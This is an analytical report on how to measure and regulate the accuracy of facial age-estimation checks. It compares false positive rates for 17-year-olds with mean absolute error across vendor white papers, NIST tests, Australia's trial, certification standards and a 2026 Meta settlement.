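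An adult is about 36.4 times as likely to pass as a 17-year-old (87.4% versus 2.4%), so the check multiplies the number of adults per minor by about 36.4. If nine adults take the check for every minor, about 328 adults pass for every minor who does, compared with about 36 if equal numbers take it.

Judging age-check software by the share of minors among the people it admits could rank two products in the wrong order. At a challenge age of 25, roc-000 admits 10.3% of 17-year-olds, more than four times the rate of regula-000. On the website with 1,000 minors, roc-000 would admit 103 of them and 8,109 adults, so minors would be 1.3% of those who pass, half the share for regula-000 on the website with 5,000 minors.

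The ages of the adults matter too. If all 9,000 adults on the first website were 20 years old, only 12% of them, or 1,080 people, would pass regula-000's check. The same 24 minors would then make up 2.2% of those who pass.

### How many minors try?

An operator can't count the minors who try, because it doesn't know its users' true ages. It does know the pass rate, which is 79% on the website with 1,000 minors and 45% on the one with 5,000. The operator could work out the number of minors from the pass rate only if it already knew the ages of its adult users, because a website with no minors and somewhat more 20-year-olds would also have a pass rate of 79%.

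Surveys offer another way to estimate how many minors try to get past age checks. *Children are drawing moustaches on their faces to fool online age checks* (Farrant, 2026) describes an Internet Matters survey of 1,270 UK children aged 9 to 16 and their parents. A third of the children said they had bypassed an online age check in the past two months. In NIST's model, only about 4% of people aged 9 to 16 would try to get into a service for adults.

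The two figures measure different things, however. The survey covers checks on social media and games as well as pornography, and many of those services have age limits below 18. The Age Verification Providers Association, the industry's trade body, says in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that the most common method was to enter a false date of birth, which 13% of the children reported. The FPR of a face check doesn't measure how often children get past a web form this way.

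The survey also leaves out 17-year-olds, who make nearly two-thirds of the attempts in the city example. A question about bypassing a check also doesn't count children who tried and failed, but the formula must include them.

Other surveys provide data closer to what the formula requires. The UK government's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* separates ages 11 to 12, 13 to 15 and 16 to 17. An analyst would still have to split the oldest group, because the model assumes that 17-year-olds are 2.7 times as likely to try as 16-year-olds. Ofcom's *Experiences of Age Assurance, Use of VPNs* lists a survey of people aged 16 and over who say they have accessed pornography online, so it leaves out anyone whom an age check kept from accessing any.

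The most useful data would be the number of people of each age who were given a face check on a service for adults in a given period, whether or not they passed. Until someone collects that data, a regulator could calculate the number of minors admitted under several assumptions about who attempts the check, and publish the range.

### Repeated attempts

So far, each minor has tried once. If a website allowed $n$ attempts, each with an independent chance $q$ of success, the chance of passing at least once would be

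$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

For $q$ = 2.4%, this gives 11.4% after five attempts and 21.6% after ten.

But attempts by the same person aren't independent. NIST tested 33 algorithms on the daily self-portraits of Noah Kalina, whose age they tended to overestimate. The mean absolute error (MAE) on his face ranged from 3.0 to 10.8 years across the algorithms, while the average change between consecutive photographs ranged from only about 1.0 to 3.1 years. The algorithm with the largest MAE had the smallest daily change, so taking another picture the next day would hardly have corrected its error.

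Kalina is one adult man, so his results can't show how common such lasting errors are among teenagers. These errors affect how many minors pass when they can try repeatedly. Suppose, for example, that 2% of 17-year-olds look old enough to pass every time, and the other 98% have a 0.4% chance of passing at each attempt. The FPR for a single attempt is again 2.4%, but after five attempts only 3.9% have passed, about a third of what the formula for independent attempts predicts.

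Assuming that attempts are independent can also make a check look much safer than it is. An operator might require two successful selfies and claim that the FPR falls to 2.4% of 2.4%, or about 0.06%. In the invented example, the 2% who always pass would still get in, so the true rate would be at least 2%, more than thirty times the rate claimed.

Real errors probably have both a lasting part and a part that varies between pictures. Suppose the software overestimates a 17-year-old's age by five years on average, and each selfie adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Her average estimate is 22, so she needs a random error of at least three years to reach 25, which happens in about 2.3% of selfies. If these random errors are independent, she has about a one-in-five chance of passing within ten attempts. A 17-year-old classmate with no lasting error would need a random error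 of at least eight years, and would almost certainly never pass.

A teenager can also change their appearance between attempts. In NIST's video of a staff member, the estimates tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses. Farrant's article is about children who drew on moustaches. Neither shows how much such tricks raise the FPR for teenagers, but both suggest that a second attempt can be more likely to succeed than the first.

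A tester can avoid all these assumptions by letting real 17-year-olds use the live system, with as many attempts as the operator allows, and counting how many get in.

### Errors in the further check

The minors whom the face check stops can still get in through the further check. If a share $g$ of them pass it, the total share of minors admitted is

$$\text{FPR} + (1-\text{FPR}) \times g$$

On the website with 1,000 minors, regula-000 admits 24 and sends 976 to the further check. If 2% of those get through, for example with an older sibling's identity card, the total rises by about 20 to 44. With the challenge age raised to 28, the face check admits only 5 minors, but the further check still admits about 20, so the total is 25, and no challenge age can bring that total below 20.

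The true value of $g$ could be much higher than 2%. The Independent's *How children are tricking websites into believing they're adults* (2026) reports on the Internet Matters survey, in which one in six parents admitted helping their children bypass age checks. This figure covers all kinds of checks, so it is not an estimate of $g$. But if one in six of the stopped minors got through with a parent's help, the further check would admit 163 minors, nearly seven times as many as the face check. Raising the challenge age from 25 to 28 would then lower the total only from 187 to 171.

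Adults can help at the first stage too. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, point out that an adult can pass a check on a child's behalf, or set up an account and hand it over. This works especially well when a service checks each account only once. A minor can also use a virtual private network (VPN) to seem to be in a country that requires no check. None of these minors counts towards the FPR, because the software never misjudges their faces.

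The further check also wrongly rejects some adults. On the same website, regula-000 sends 1,134 of the 9,000 adults to the further check. Lueks and colleagues cite an estimate that 11% of US adults have no driver's licence or similar photo ID. At that rate, a website that accepted only photo ID would lock out about 125 adults, or about 188 if the challenge age were 28. The real numbers would probably be higher, because most of the adults the face check stops are young, and young adults are less likely to have ID.

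NIST tests only the face software, and Lueks and colleagues give no measured error rate for document checks. A regulator would have to ask each operator to test its further check as well, with minors who try to get past it.

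## What company reports, research papers and national trials publish

NIST publishes the chance that a person of a given age passes, but buyers and legislators often learn about an age check from a company's announcement, a policy briefing or a government trial. The figure to look for in these sources is how often a 16- or 17-year-old passes at a stated challenge age. Many give only a mean absolute error (MAE), and nobody can calculate that rate from it.

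### Yoti's results on selfies

Yoti's *Facial Age Estimation White Paper* (2025) gives both numbers for each year of age, measured on photographs of users of its app. The last three columns show the false positive rate (FPR) at three challenge ages.

| True age | Photographs | MAE (years) | T = 21 | T = 23 | T = 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 3,172 | 1.3 | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
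| 15 | 7,392 | 1.0 | 0.31% | 0.11% | 0.05% |
| 16 | 10,258 | 0.9 | 0.67% | 0.18% | 0.07% |
| 17 | 10,417 | 0.9 | 1.96% | 0.73% | 0.13% |

The software has the same MAE for 16- and 17-year-olds, but at a challenge age of 21 the 17-year-olds pass three times as often as the 16-year-olds. The 14-year-olds have the largest average error and almost never pass.

Estimating the risk from the MAE would also make it look far too small. Yoti describes its errors as tending towards a normal distribution. If they were normal and unbiased with an MAE of 0.9 years, about 0.13% of 17-year-olds would pass at a threshold of 21, assuming birthdays are spread evenly over the year. The measured rate is fifteen times that. At a threshold of 25, a normal distribution would give practically no passes, but about 14 of the 10,417 photographs passed. Other figures in the white paper also suggest that the errors are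 not normal. The standard deviation of the absolute errors for ages 16 and 17 is 0.9 years, the same as the MAE, but for a normal distribution it could be at most 0.76 times the MAE, or about 0.7 years.

Yoti's headline figure is that its software correctly estimates 99.3% of 13- to 17-year-olds as under 21. The software therefore estimates the other 0.7% as 21 or older. That rate matches the appendix's average for ages 14 to 17, which counts each age equally, but the rate at 17 is more than two and a half times as high. The headline figure is also hard to compare with earlier ones, because Yoti used a threshold of 25 to illustrate the same measure in the December 2023 edition. The 2025 software would score 99.94% at that threshold.

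Success rates close to 100% can hide large differences between groups. Yoti reports that its check stops 99.6% of 13- to 17-year-olds with the lightest skin and 98.9% of those with the darkest, and sees no discernible bias. This means that 0.4% and 1.1% pass, so minors with the darkest skin pass nearly three times as often as those with the lightest. The white paper breaks down the MAE at 17 by sex and skin tone, but gives the corresponding pass rates only for ages 13 to 17 combined.

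Germany's youth media regulator, the KJM, has cut the buffer it requires of Yoti from five years to three, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti confirms compliance for MyFace liveness tool with iBeta PAD retests*. Yoti pointed to lower error rates and smaller MAEs around ages 17 to 20. Better software can make up for a smaller buffer, but for the model in the table, the same cut, from a challenge age of 23 to 21, raises the FPR at 17 from 0.73% to 1.96%, while the MAE stays at 0.9 years.

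### Announcements that give only an average

Yoti calls MAE an easy proxy for accuracy, and explains on the same page that wrongly admitting minors is the main concern because it can put an operator in breach of the law. Other companies publish only MAE.

ROC announced in March 2026 that it had the lowest MAE for ages 13 to 16, and its chief executive credited a focus on "accuracy at the boundaries that matter". The announcement gives MAEs for several groups, such as 2.5 years for South Asian women and 2.9 years for West African women, but it doesn't give a pass rate at any boundary.

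Cognitec (2025) led with an average rank, which is even less closely related to the pass rate than MAE is. Its algorithm had the best average rank across both sexes and six regions, and the lowest average MAE. A rank can change when a competitor submits new software, even if Cognitec's own errors stay the same. The company could have led with a relevant result, since Biometric Update reported that Cognitec's algorithm was in the top five for FPR at Challenge 25 on the Application photographs in the same round of tests.

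### Do NIST's photographs make the software look worse?

Biometric Update reported that the Age Verification Providers Association welcomed that round of results but called the absolute size of the errors "somewhat misleading", because the test photographs differ in quality from those in real use. The association said results are typically more accurate in practice.

The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing body, tested Yoti's September 2024 model on images from mobile phones and measured a mean absolute error of 1.1 years for 18-year-olds. NIST measured 2.63 years for the same model on visa photographs. Yoti also publishes a table comparing the challenge ages needed to keep the false positive rate for 17-year-olds down to a given level. The NIST figures in the table match those for yoti-001, Yoti's first entry.

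| Target FPR at age 17 | NIST Application | NIST mugshots | Yoti's own selfies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 26 | 21 | 19 |
| 5% | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| 1% | 32 | 28 | 23 |

According to Biometric Update, Yoti's chief executive, Robin Tombs, thinks the larger mugshots are the NIST images most like a phone selfie. Even on those mugshots, Yoti needed a challenge age five years higher than on its own photographs to reach 1%.

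Picture quality may not explain the whole gap. Yoti's test photographs come from users of the same app as most of its training photographs, so the software may estimate these users' ages more accurately than other people's. They also have little reason to try to look older, because they are setting up an account with an identity document. Live tests with teenagers would show how much each factor matters.

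The choice of photographs affects the FPR much more than the MAE. Yoti's average errors for ages 13 to 16 are about 1.2 years on its own selfies, compared with about 2 years for its mid-2025 algorithm, yoti-003, on NIST's visa photographs. But at a challenge age of 25, yoti-003 admitted 6.7% of 17-year-olds on the Application photographs, about fifty times the 0.13% in the white paper. The white paper probably covers the same model, though the visa and Application photographs are different sets. An operator who heard only that real errors are "smaller" than NIST's couldn't know which of these rates to expect.

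### Reading the average as a limit

People also mistake the MAE for the largest error the software is likely to make. Even Yoti does this when it explains that an MAE of 1.3 years for children aged 6 to 12 means the software would estimate them to within 1.3 years of their age. If errors are normally distributed and unbiased, about 42% of the estimates are off by more than 1.3 years.

Lueks and colleagues make a similar mistake in their review of age assurance. They write that the best algorithms in NIST's 2024 tests had an MAE of around 3 to 5 years for teenagers, and conclude that in the worst case a typical 17-year-old might be taken for "20+", or for 13 or 14. They get these ages by adding or subtracting roughly the average error. "20+" allows for higher estimates, but a reader would reasonably conclude that a challenge age a little above 20 stops nearly all 17-year-olds.

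With an MAE of 3 years and normal, unbiased errors, 21% of people who have just turned 17 would get an estimate of 20 or more, and about 1.7% would get 25 or more. With an MAE of 5 years, the share estimated at 25 or more rises to 10%. An estimate of 20 for a 17-year-old is therefore common and far from the worst case. Lueks and colleagues are right to be cautious about age estimation, but their argument understates how large the errors can be.

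POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes accuracy almost entirely in terms of MAE in a 2026 briefing. It quotes a government study's statement that with an average error of one or two years, a 16-year-old could be mistaken for 18. That is true, but Yoti's results show that some 16-year-olds will be mistaken for 21 or even 25, despite an average error below one year. POST then asks what level of accuracy Parliament should consider sufficient. A member could use the briefing's figures to answer only in years, but the decision is about how many children pass the check.

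### One average error at two age limits

Athar and colleagues show how little can be concluded from a single MAE. Their software for India's identity records has an MAE of 2.94 years across all ages, and they tested it at the age limits for adult rights and pensions. They also tried a tolerance band of 2.7 years on either side of 60. The software then classifies a person as over 60 if the estimate is at least 62.7 and under 60 if it is below 57.3. Anyone in between must show documents.

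| Age limit | Band (years) | Too young, judged old enough | Old enough, judged too young |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | None | 5.67% | 2.35% |
| 18 | 1.8 | 2.15% | 0.78% |
| 18 | 2.9 | 1% | 0.38% |
| 60 | None | 2.59% | 21.39% |
| 60 | 2.7 | 1% | 11.04% |
| 60 | 6.0 | 0.17% | 3.59% |

The 21.39% refers to people who are entitled to a pension but whom the software estimates to be too young. This is the opposite of the error that lets a 17-year-old into an adult website. The lesson still applies to teenagers because both error rates depend on how many estimates fall on the wrong side of an age threshold.

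The band nearly halves the rate of wrongful rejection without changing any estimate, because borderline cases go to a document check and no longer count as errors. Hanaoka and colleagues would count an adult sent for documents as a false negative, so the 11.04% isn't comparable with NIST's rates. Athar and colleagues also chose the 2.7 years by looking at the test results, and they warn that such figures are likely to make the system look better than it is.

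The pooled FPR of 5.67% at 18 could include a very high rate among 17-year-olds. If the test had equal numbers of people at each of the 18 ages from 0 to 17, and every minor who passed was 17, about 100% of the 17-year-olds would have passed. The true figure is surely much lower.

### Australia's national trial

Australia's government paid for a trial of age-checking technology before the country's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* announced that the technology is effective in protecting young people online. The evidence on age estimation is in the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), which covers 13 companies and about 28,000 tests on facial images, mostly of school students. Its main accuracy result is that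 the best systems had a mean absolute error of 1.3 to 1.5 years.

The tables behind the headline are more informative. This one combines six companies' systems at an age limit of 16, apparently with no buffer.

| True age | Tests | MAE (years) | Share who pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 13 | 1,438 | 2.99 | 25% |
| 13 | 1,245 | 2.76 | 38% |
| 14 | 1,329 | 2.91 | 59% |
| 15 | 374 | 3.02 | 73% |
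| 16 | 770 | 2.70 | 86% |
| 17 | 901 | 2.41 | 91% |

The MAE was close to three years across the ages under 16, but the share of children wrongly admitted rose with age, from a quarter to 73% among 15-year-olds. The systems admitted 86% of 16-year-olds, who met the minimum age.

The pass rates also show a bias that the MAE does not. Taken together, these systems passed 59% of the 14-year-olds, each of whom needed an overestimate of more than a year to pass. If errors were equally likely to go either way, fewer than half would have passed.

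The trial's full results were worse than those in the table, because the evaluators left out two companies that did consistently poorly at this limit. They said including them would unfairly skew the figures. That may be reasonable for describing the better products, but someone choosing among all the products on sale needs the poor results too.

Some of the trial's commentary contradicts its tables. The text describes 11- and 12-year-olds as reliably rejected at a limit of 13, but the table for that limit shows 47% of 11-year-olds and 63% of 12-year-olds passing. For the limit of 16, the text gives wrongful rejection rates of 8.5% at age 16 and 2.6% at 17, but the table gives 13.9% and 8.7%.

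The evaluators make a more serious mistake about the buffer. At the limit of 13, the systems accept more than 95% of eligible users only from age 16 upwards, so the evaluators infer that a service for over-13s should admit people estimated to be at least 16. But the 95% figure is for people who are actually 16 or older, rather than people the software estimates to be that old. The trial's other table shows roughly what would happen under such a rule, because when the required estimate was 16, a quarter of under-13s still passed and 62% of 13-year-olds, who would be entitled to use the service, did not.

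The evaluators say that nobody should use age estimation without a buffer, and that expecting it to enforce an exact limit is a fundamental misunderstanding of the technology. It would have been natural for them to publish the pass rate at each age for several challenge ages, as Yoti does. Their tables are for limits of 13 and 16, so a reader can't work out how often a 17-year-old would pass a check for 18 with the challenge age set at 21 or 25. The headline statistic for 18, a "true positive rate" of at least 92% for most systems, measures how often they accept adults.

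John Pane, who chairs the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025 over its preliminary findings. The group's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released* repeats the complaint that the evidence contradicted some of the favourable claims. The tables support that complaint, at least on the rejection of 11- and 12-year-olds.

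### How many minors a test needs

Six companies shared the 374 tests of 15-year-olds, or about 62 each. Sixty-two tests were enough to show that most 15-year-olds passed, but would have been far too few to show that a good product stops nearly all of them.

Suppose a tester tries $n$ minors and none of them passes. If the true FPR is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

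$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The true rate could still be as high as 4.8% after 62 tests with no passes. A tester needs about 300 minors with no passes to show that the rate is below 1%. Yoti's "0.00%" for 14-year-olds at a challenge age of 25 comes from 3,172 photographs, so the true rate could be up to about 0.09%.

Three hundred minors is the minimum, and a good product can easily fail a test of that size by chance. If its true FPR is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, there is only a 22% chance that none of the 300 minors passes the age check. In a larger test, a few minors can pass and the results can still show a rate below 1%.

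| Minors who pass | Minors needed to show a rate below 1% |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 475 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 5 | 1,050 |
| 10 | 1,700 |

These numbers apply to each age and group separately. Three hundred minors spread over ages 13 to 17 would include about 60 aged 17, and testing the younger ones would reveal little about how often 17-year-olds pass. To cover five ages, two sexes and Yoti's three skin tones, a tester would need 30 groups of 300, or 9,000 minors, even if nobody passed. The minors must also be different people, because repeated selfies of one person tend to share the same error.

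Photographs of minors with reliable birth dates are hard to get. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026) was commissioned to examine data gaps in age assurance, but came to focus on the lack of facial images for training and testing. Yoti has over 10,000 test photographs at age 17 and a third as many at 14, and says that collecting properly consented images of children under 13 is a significant challenge.

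A trial can include many people but few or no minors. In trials at four British supermarket groups in 2022, about 99,800 shoppers used Yoti's face check or a digital identity app, and the shops identified no underage sales. Yoti cites this as a success, but nobody knows how many of those shoppers were minors, so the upper limit of $3/n$ on the pass rate can't be calculated. Two of the retailers also sent in test purchasers, and the system rejected all of them. Yoti doesn't say how many there were. If there were 20, the true pass rate for such people could still have been 14%. The testers were also 18 or 19, so they were not minors.

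## What technical standards require to be measured

A certificate usually means that an outside body has tested whether the software makes the right decision, but like the mean absolute error (MAE), it may not tell a buyer how likely the software is to admit a minor. Two products certified under the main British scheme could differ widely in how many 17-year-olds they admit, and the international standard on which the scheme is based sets no limit at all.

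### ISO/IEC 27566

*Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) is Part 1 of ISO/IEC 27566, an international standard for age assurance. It provides a common vocabulary and framework and leaves the choice of method and age limit to policy makers. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, published the same text as *Age assurance systems* (2026).

Part 1 defines classification accuracy as the percentage of age assurance results that are correct. This measure applies to a passport check, a face estimate or an inference from something like a credit card, because all of them can produce a yes or a no. MAE can't be used to compare these methods, because a passport check has no typical error in years.

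Classification accuracy combines two kinds of mistake, admitting minors and rejecting adults, and it depends on how many of the people tested are minors. If a tenth are, software that admits everyone is 90% accurate.

The standard also defines a false positive as a positive result that should have been negative. It lets a website ask whether someone is over or under an age, so a false positive can mean that a minor was judged to be over the age or that an adult was judged to be under it. A company that reports a false positive rate (FPR) should state which of these it counted.

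The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Certification Scheme for Age Assurance Systems and Components* (2025) paraphrases the standard's requirements. One is to measure and state classification performance for each relevant configuration. Challenge ages of 21 and 25 are presumably different configurations, so a company should give separate figures for them. Another requirement concerns "outcome error parity", the consistency of error rates across demographic groups. Neither requirement mentions separate results for each year of age.

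*Decoding ISO 27566-1 age assurance systems*, a guide from the software vendor Paravision, explains that the standard deliberately sets no fixed thresholds. The standard therefore does not limit the share of 17-year-olds who pass an age check.

### Limits in an early draft

ISO/IEC's *Information technology, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2023), a working draft for a companion part, did contain limits. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of adults who pass and the share of minors who don't:

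$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\text{FPR})}{2} = 1 - \frac{\text{FPR}+\text{FNR}}{2}$$

Here FNR is the false negative rate, the share of adults who face a further check. Software that admits everyone scores only 50% on this measure, however few minors are in the test. The last column of the table shows the highest possible FPR at each level, calculated by assuming that the software never stops an adult.

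| Level in the 2023 draft | Minimum balanced accuracy | Highest possible FPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 90% | 20% |
| Standard | 99% | 2% |
| Enhanced | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| Strict | 99.99% | 0.02% |

Under the draft, a face check with a large buffer would have had difficulty getting past the lowest level, because the draft counts an adult whose estimate falls between the legal age and the challenge age as a "no". At a challenge age of 25, software that always returned the exact age would stop 13.0% of adults if their ages were spread evenly from 18 to 71, giving it a balanced accuracy of 93.5%.

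Balanced accuracy can also favour a smaller buffer. In NIST's published scores, which mostly reflect 14-year-olds, lowering regula-000's challenge age from 25 to 22 raises the share of minors admitted from 0.3% to 2.1% and cuts the share of adults stopped from 12.6% to 6.9%. Balanced accuracy therefore rises from 93.6% to 95.5%. A company trying to reach a higher level would have had a reason to lower the challenge age, even though doing so admits seven times as many minors.

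The drafters wrote that false positives are "more critical to minimise" than false negatives, because false positives can cause harm, while false negatives mostly cause inconvenience. They asked companies to report errors in years and error rates for yes-or-no decisions, where each applies, along with differences by characteristics such as gender or race. They noted that mistakes are more likely near the age limit, but their list of required results did not include an error rate for each year of age.

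They also warned that MAE alone is "not sufficiently informative" and recommended adding the standard deviation of the absolute errors. Their example shows that this may not be enough. For 300 invented people aged 14 to 18, the MAE is 3.0 years and the standard deviation is 2.3. From these they calculate a 95% range of 0 to 7.5 years for one person's error, but they also report that 95% of the absolute errors lie between 1.2 and 8.5 years. Only the first range suggests that the eight-year overestimate a 17-year-old needs to pass Challenge 25 is very rare.

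Another proposal was to measure how serious the false positives are, since admitting a 13-year-old is worse than admitting a 17-year-old. The drafters suggested averaging the gap between the estimated age and the age limit, which doesn't distinguish these two cases. If the limit is 18 and the software estimates both children at 19, each counts as a one-year error. The gap between the true age and the limit would be five years for the 13-year-old and one year for the 17-year-old.

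### The public draft of Part 3

The 2023 draft seems to have become Part 3 of the standard, because ISO/IEC listed a draft with the same title under that number in 2024. Part 3 is now titled *Approaches to analysis or comparison*. McConvey (2026), in *Part 3 of international age assurance systems, covering analysis*, reported in September that Part 3 had entered public draft and that it includes guidance for comparing systems that use verification, estimation and inference.

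*Adoption of ISO/IEC 27566-3*, from the British standards body BSI, lists the lack of internationally recognised standards for levels of assurance as one reason for the series. The scope of Part 3 covers "considerations" for comparing systems, as well as metrics and indicators of effectiveness. The scope does not specify MAE or error rates at a threshold, or mention results by age. "Considerations" suggests advice more than pass marks, and the text can still change before publication. A company's claim to follow Part 3 would therefore not be enough to show how many 17-year-olds its product admits, and a buyer would still need to see the figures.

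### IEEE 2089.1

In May 2024, IEEE, an engineers' professional body, published its own standard for online age verification, which also covers age estimation. IEEE SA's *IEEE Online Age Verification Certification Program* lists six indicators of confidence, with four levels. The indicators include accuracy, measures against fraud and how often the service repeats the check.

*IEEE 2089.1-2024*, from the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation, lists four levels of confidence: asserted, standard, enhanced and strict. *What is IEEE 2089?* (Chen, 2026), a guide published by Persona, adds a fifth, "basic".

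IEEE SA does not give error rates for these levels on its certification page. Biometric Update's *ACCS partners with IEEE on certification program for 2089.1 age assurance standard* reports that, according to Tony Allen of the Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS), the standard contains specific metrics and a product has to reach certain results. A buyer who relies on an IEEE certificate should look up what its accuracy level means in the standard, which costs $77. A limit on all errors across all ages would allow large differences at age 17, which a low enough limit on the FPR for 17-year-olds at a stated challenge age would prevent.

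Different bodies use the same level names for different error limits. The 2023 ISO/IEC draft allowed an average error rate of one in 10,000 at its "strict" level, while the British scheme allows one in 100.

### PAS 1296 and the Age Check Certification Scheme

PAS 1296 was a British specification for age checks, published in 2018. Guest and colleagues say it offers some guidance for testing. The Age Check Certification Scheme, which used to certify products against it, summarises the specification's approach to effectiveness as "implied success/error". PAS 1296 has been replaced, and certificates that refer to it are out of date.

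The scheme's current rules follow ISO/IEC 27566-1 and add four levels, which first appeared in a 2024 addendum.

| Level | Minimum classification accuracy | Minimum number of people tested | Suitable for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 80% | 30 | Low risk |
| Effective | 90% | 300 in one demographic group | Moderate risk |
| Highly Effective | 95% | 300 in each of three skin tones and both genders | High risk |
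| Strict | 99% | 3,000 across several groups and environments | Very high risk |

The percentages are shares of correct results, so they count mistakes about adults and minors together. No level has a maximum false positive rate or a set challenge age. The rules require test populations to vary in age, but they don't specify the proportion of minors or 17-year-olds.

These gaps make a large difference in practice. The next table shows the calculated accuracy of two algorithms from NIST's test at a challenge age of 25, where regula-000 admits 2.4% of 17-year-olds and viante-000 admits 37.3%. The calculation uses only 17-year-olds as minors and spreads the adults evenly over ages 18 to 71. The definition of accuracy does not specify how to count people sent to a further check, so the table shows two possibilities. The levels are based on accuracy alone, assuming the test is large enough.

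| Minors in the test | People sent to a further check | regula-000 | viante-000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Count as "no" | 88.4%, Basic | 93.0%, Effective |
| 10% | Left out | 99.7%, Strict | 95.9%, Highly Effective |
| 50% | Count as "no" | 92.5%, Effective | 79.6%, no level |
| 50% | Left out | 97.3%, Highly Effective | 72.1%, no level |

In the first row, viante-000 admits about fifteen times as many 17-year-olds but gets the higher level because it stops fewer adults, who outnumber minors nine to one. With equal numbers of minors and adults, the order reverses and viante-000 does not reach even the lowest level.

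Two products can also share a level and have very different FPRs. Under the conditions in the second row, roc-000 would be 98.7% accurate and therefore Highly Effective, like viante-000. But it admits 10.3% of 17-year-olds, just over a quarter of viante-000's rate.

A higher level narrows the possible range. If 17-year-olds make up a share $s$ of the results counted and the accuracy is $A$, the most that their FPR can be is

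$$\text{FPR}(17) \le \frac{1-A}{s}$$

If 17-year-olds make up a tenth of the results, up to 10% of them could pass with a Strict product and up to 50% with a Highly Effective one. At the two lower levels, all of them could pass.

Testing by demographic group shows how often 17-year-olds pass only if they are a separate group. For Highly Effective, the scheme also allows a smaller test of 400 people, with at least 50 in each key group, if the tester sets the statistical rules in advance. One of its example rules requires 95% confidence that the accuracy is at least 95%, which allows about 12 errors among 400 people. If 50 of the 400 were 17 years old and all 12 errors were among them, 24% of the 17-year-olds would have passed. Under the example rules, the tester reports results for each group but flags a poor result only if it falls below a minimum set locally.

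The scheme requires companies to prevent customer websites from changing a certified product's settings in ways that reduce its effectiveness, such as lowering a threshold. This is useful, but lowering the challenge age can raise classification accuracy because it sends fewer adults to a further check. A tester who judged effectiveness by accuracy alone might not notice the harm.

Software updates raise a similar problem, because a company can make minor changes without a new audit. A change counts as minor if it leaves the declared accuracy level and the product's other main characteristics the same. An update could therefore double the FPR at age 17 without triggering a new audit, although an auditor should review it at the next annual visit.

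The full results are more useful than the level. The scheme requires a table of error rates with their statistical uncertainty, the sample size and the groups covered, and companies must normally publish a summary. A buyer can ask for the FPR at 17, but the rules don't guarantee that the table will include it.

In an earlier report for the ICO, the people who run the scheme recommended a more informative set of three measures for yes-or-no checks: the share of adults who pass, the FPR, and the share of people who pass who are old enough. The FPR would have shown the difference between regula-000 and viante-000.

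### Why standards bodies leave the limits to regulators

The acceptable risk differs between uses, so there is good reason for an international standard not to set one limit. ISO/IEC 27566 applies to weapons, alcohol and online content, and a country might tolerate an FPR of 5% at age 17 for some films but not for knives. In a chat room for children, the more dangerous mistake is to admit an adult. The number of minors who try to get in and the harm to adults who are wrongly turned away also vary.

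These differences justify not setting a maximum rate, but they don't explain why a standard shouldn't specify which rate to report. A standard could require every company to publish the FPR for people less than a year under the age limit, at each challenge age it offers, with the number of people tested and separate results by sex and skin tone. Each regulator could then decide how high a rate to accept.

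The Age Check Certification Scheme already requires testers to apply any tests or thresholds that a national regulator specifies and to record the results on the certificate as "local indicators". If a regulator used this rule to require the false positive rate (FPR) at age 17 for a stated challenge age, buyers could compare certified products by the proportion of 17-year-olds they admit.

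## What regulators and a 2026 settlement with Meta ask for

In August 2026, Meta agreed to limits on how often its age checks may mistake a minor for an adult. The limits apply to the false positive rate (FPR), not the mean absolute error (MAE). New York has set similar limits for personalised social media feeds. Regulators in the UK, the European Union and Australia want accurate age checks but have not set a maximum error rate.

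### The limits Meta agreed to

The settlement ends a lawsuit in which US states accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) announced on August 26 that a coalition of 51 attorneys general had reached the settlement, which was subject to court approval. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* reports that a federal judge entered it as a consent judgment the same day.

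The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes the settlement, quotes the agreement at length. EFF's *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Bad Deal Teens and All Social Media Users* (2026) counts 52 attorneys general because it includes Guam's. Every state takes part except Florida, New Mexico and Texas.

Meta has one year to apply at least one age check to every Facebook and Instagram user in those places. Users the check classifies as 13 to 17 get a restricted account. By default, they can spend up to two hours a day on the two services combined, and between midnight and 6 a.m. they can only send messages. A minor the check classifies as an adult does not get these restrictions.

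The agreement sets these maximum rates:

| Type of age check | Time to comply | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensed from another company | 1 year | 3% | 10% |
| Developed by Meta | 1 year | 7% | 14% |
| Developed by Meta | 2 years | 5% | 10% |

EFF's own summary gives 3% for both types of check, but the clause it quotes allows 5% for Meta's own methods.

Meta can't get the looser limits by building its own copy of a commercial product, because the agreement treats a method that is functionally identical to a commercial one as commercial. An ordinary face check would therefore probably have to meet the 3% and 10% limits no matter who developed it. The looser limits would mainly help methods such as inferring age from a user's activity.

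The clause lets Meta and its suppliers choose any challenge age that keeps the error rates within the limits. In NIST's August 2025 results, a 10% error rate among 17-year-olds required a challenge age between 22 and 31, depending on the algorithm, with a median of 25.

### What two age bands reveal and hide

With one limit for all teenagers, a company could offset a high error rate at 17 with a low one at 13. Suppose a test includes equal numbers of people at each age from 13 to 17. Software that admits 3% of the younger band and 10% of the older one has an overall FPR of 5.8%. A single limit of 5.8% would also allow software that admits 29% of 17-year-olds and nobody younger. With separate limits for the two bands, the rate at 17 can't go above 20%.

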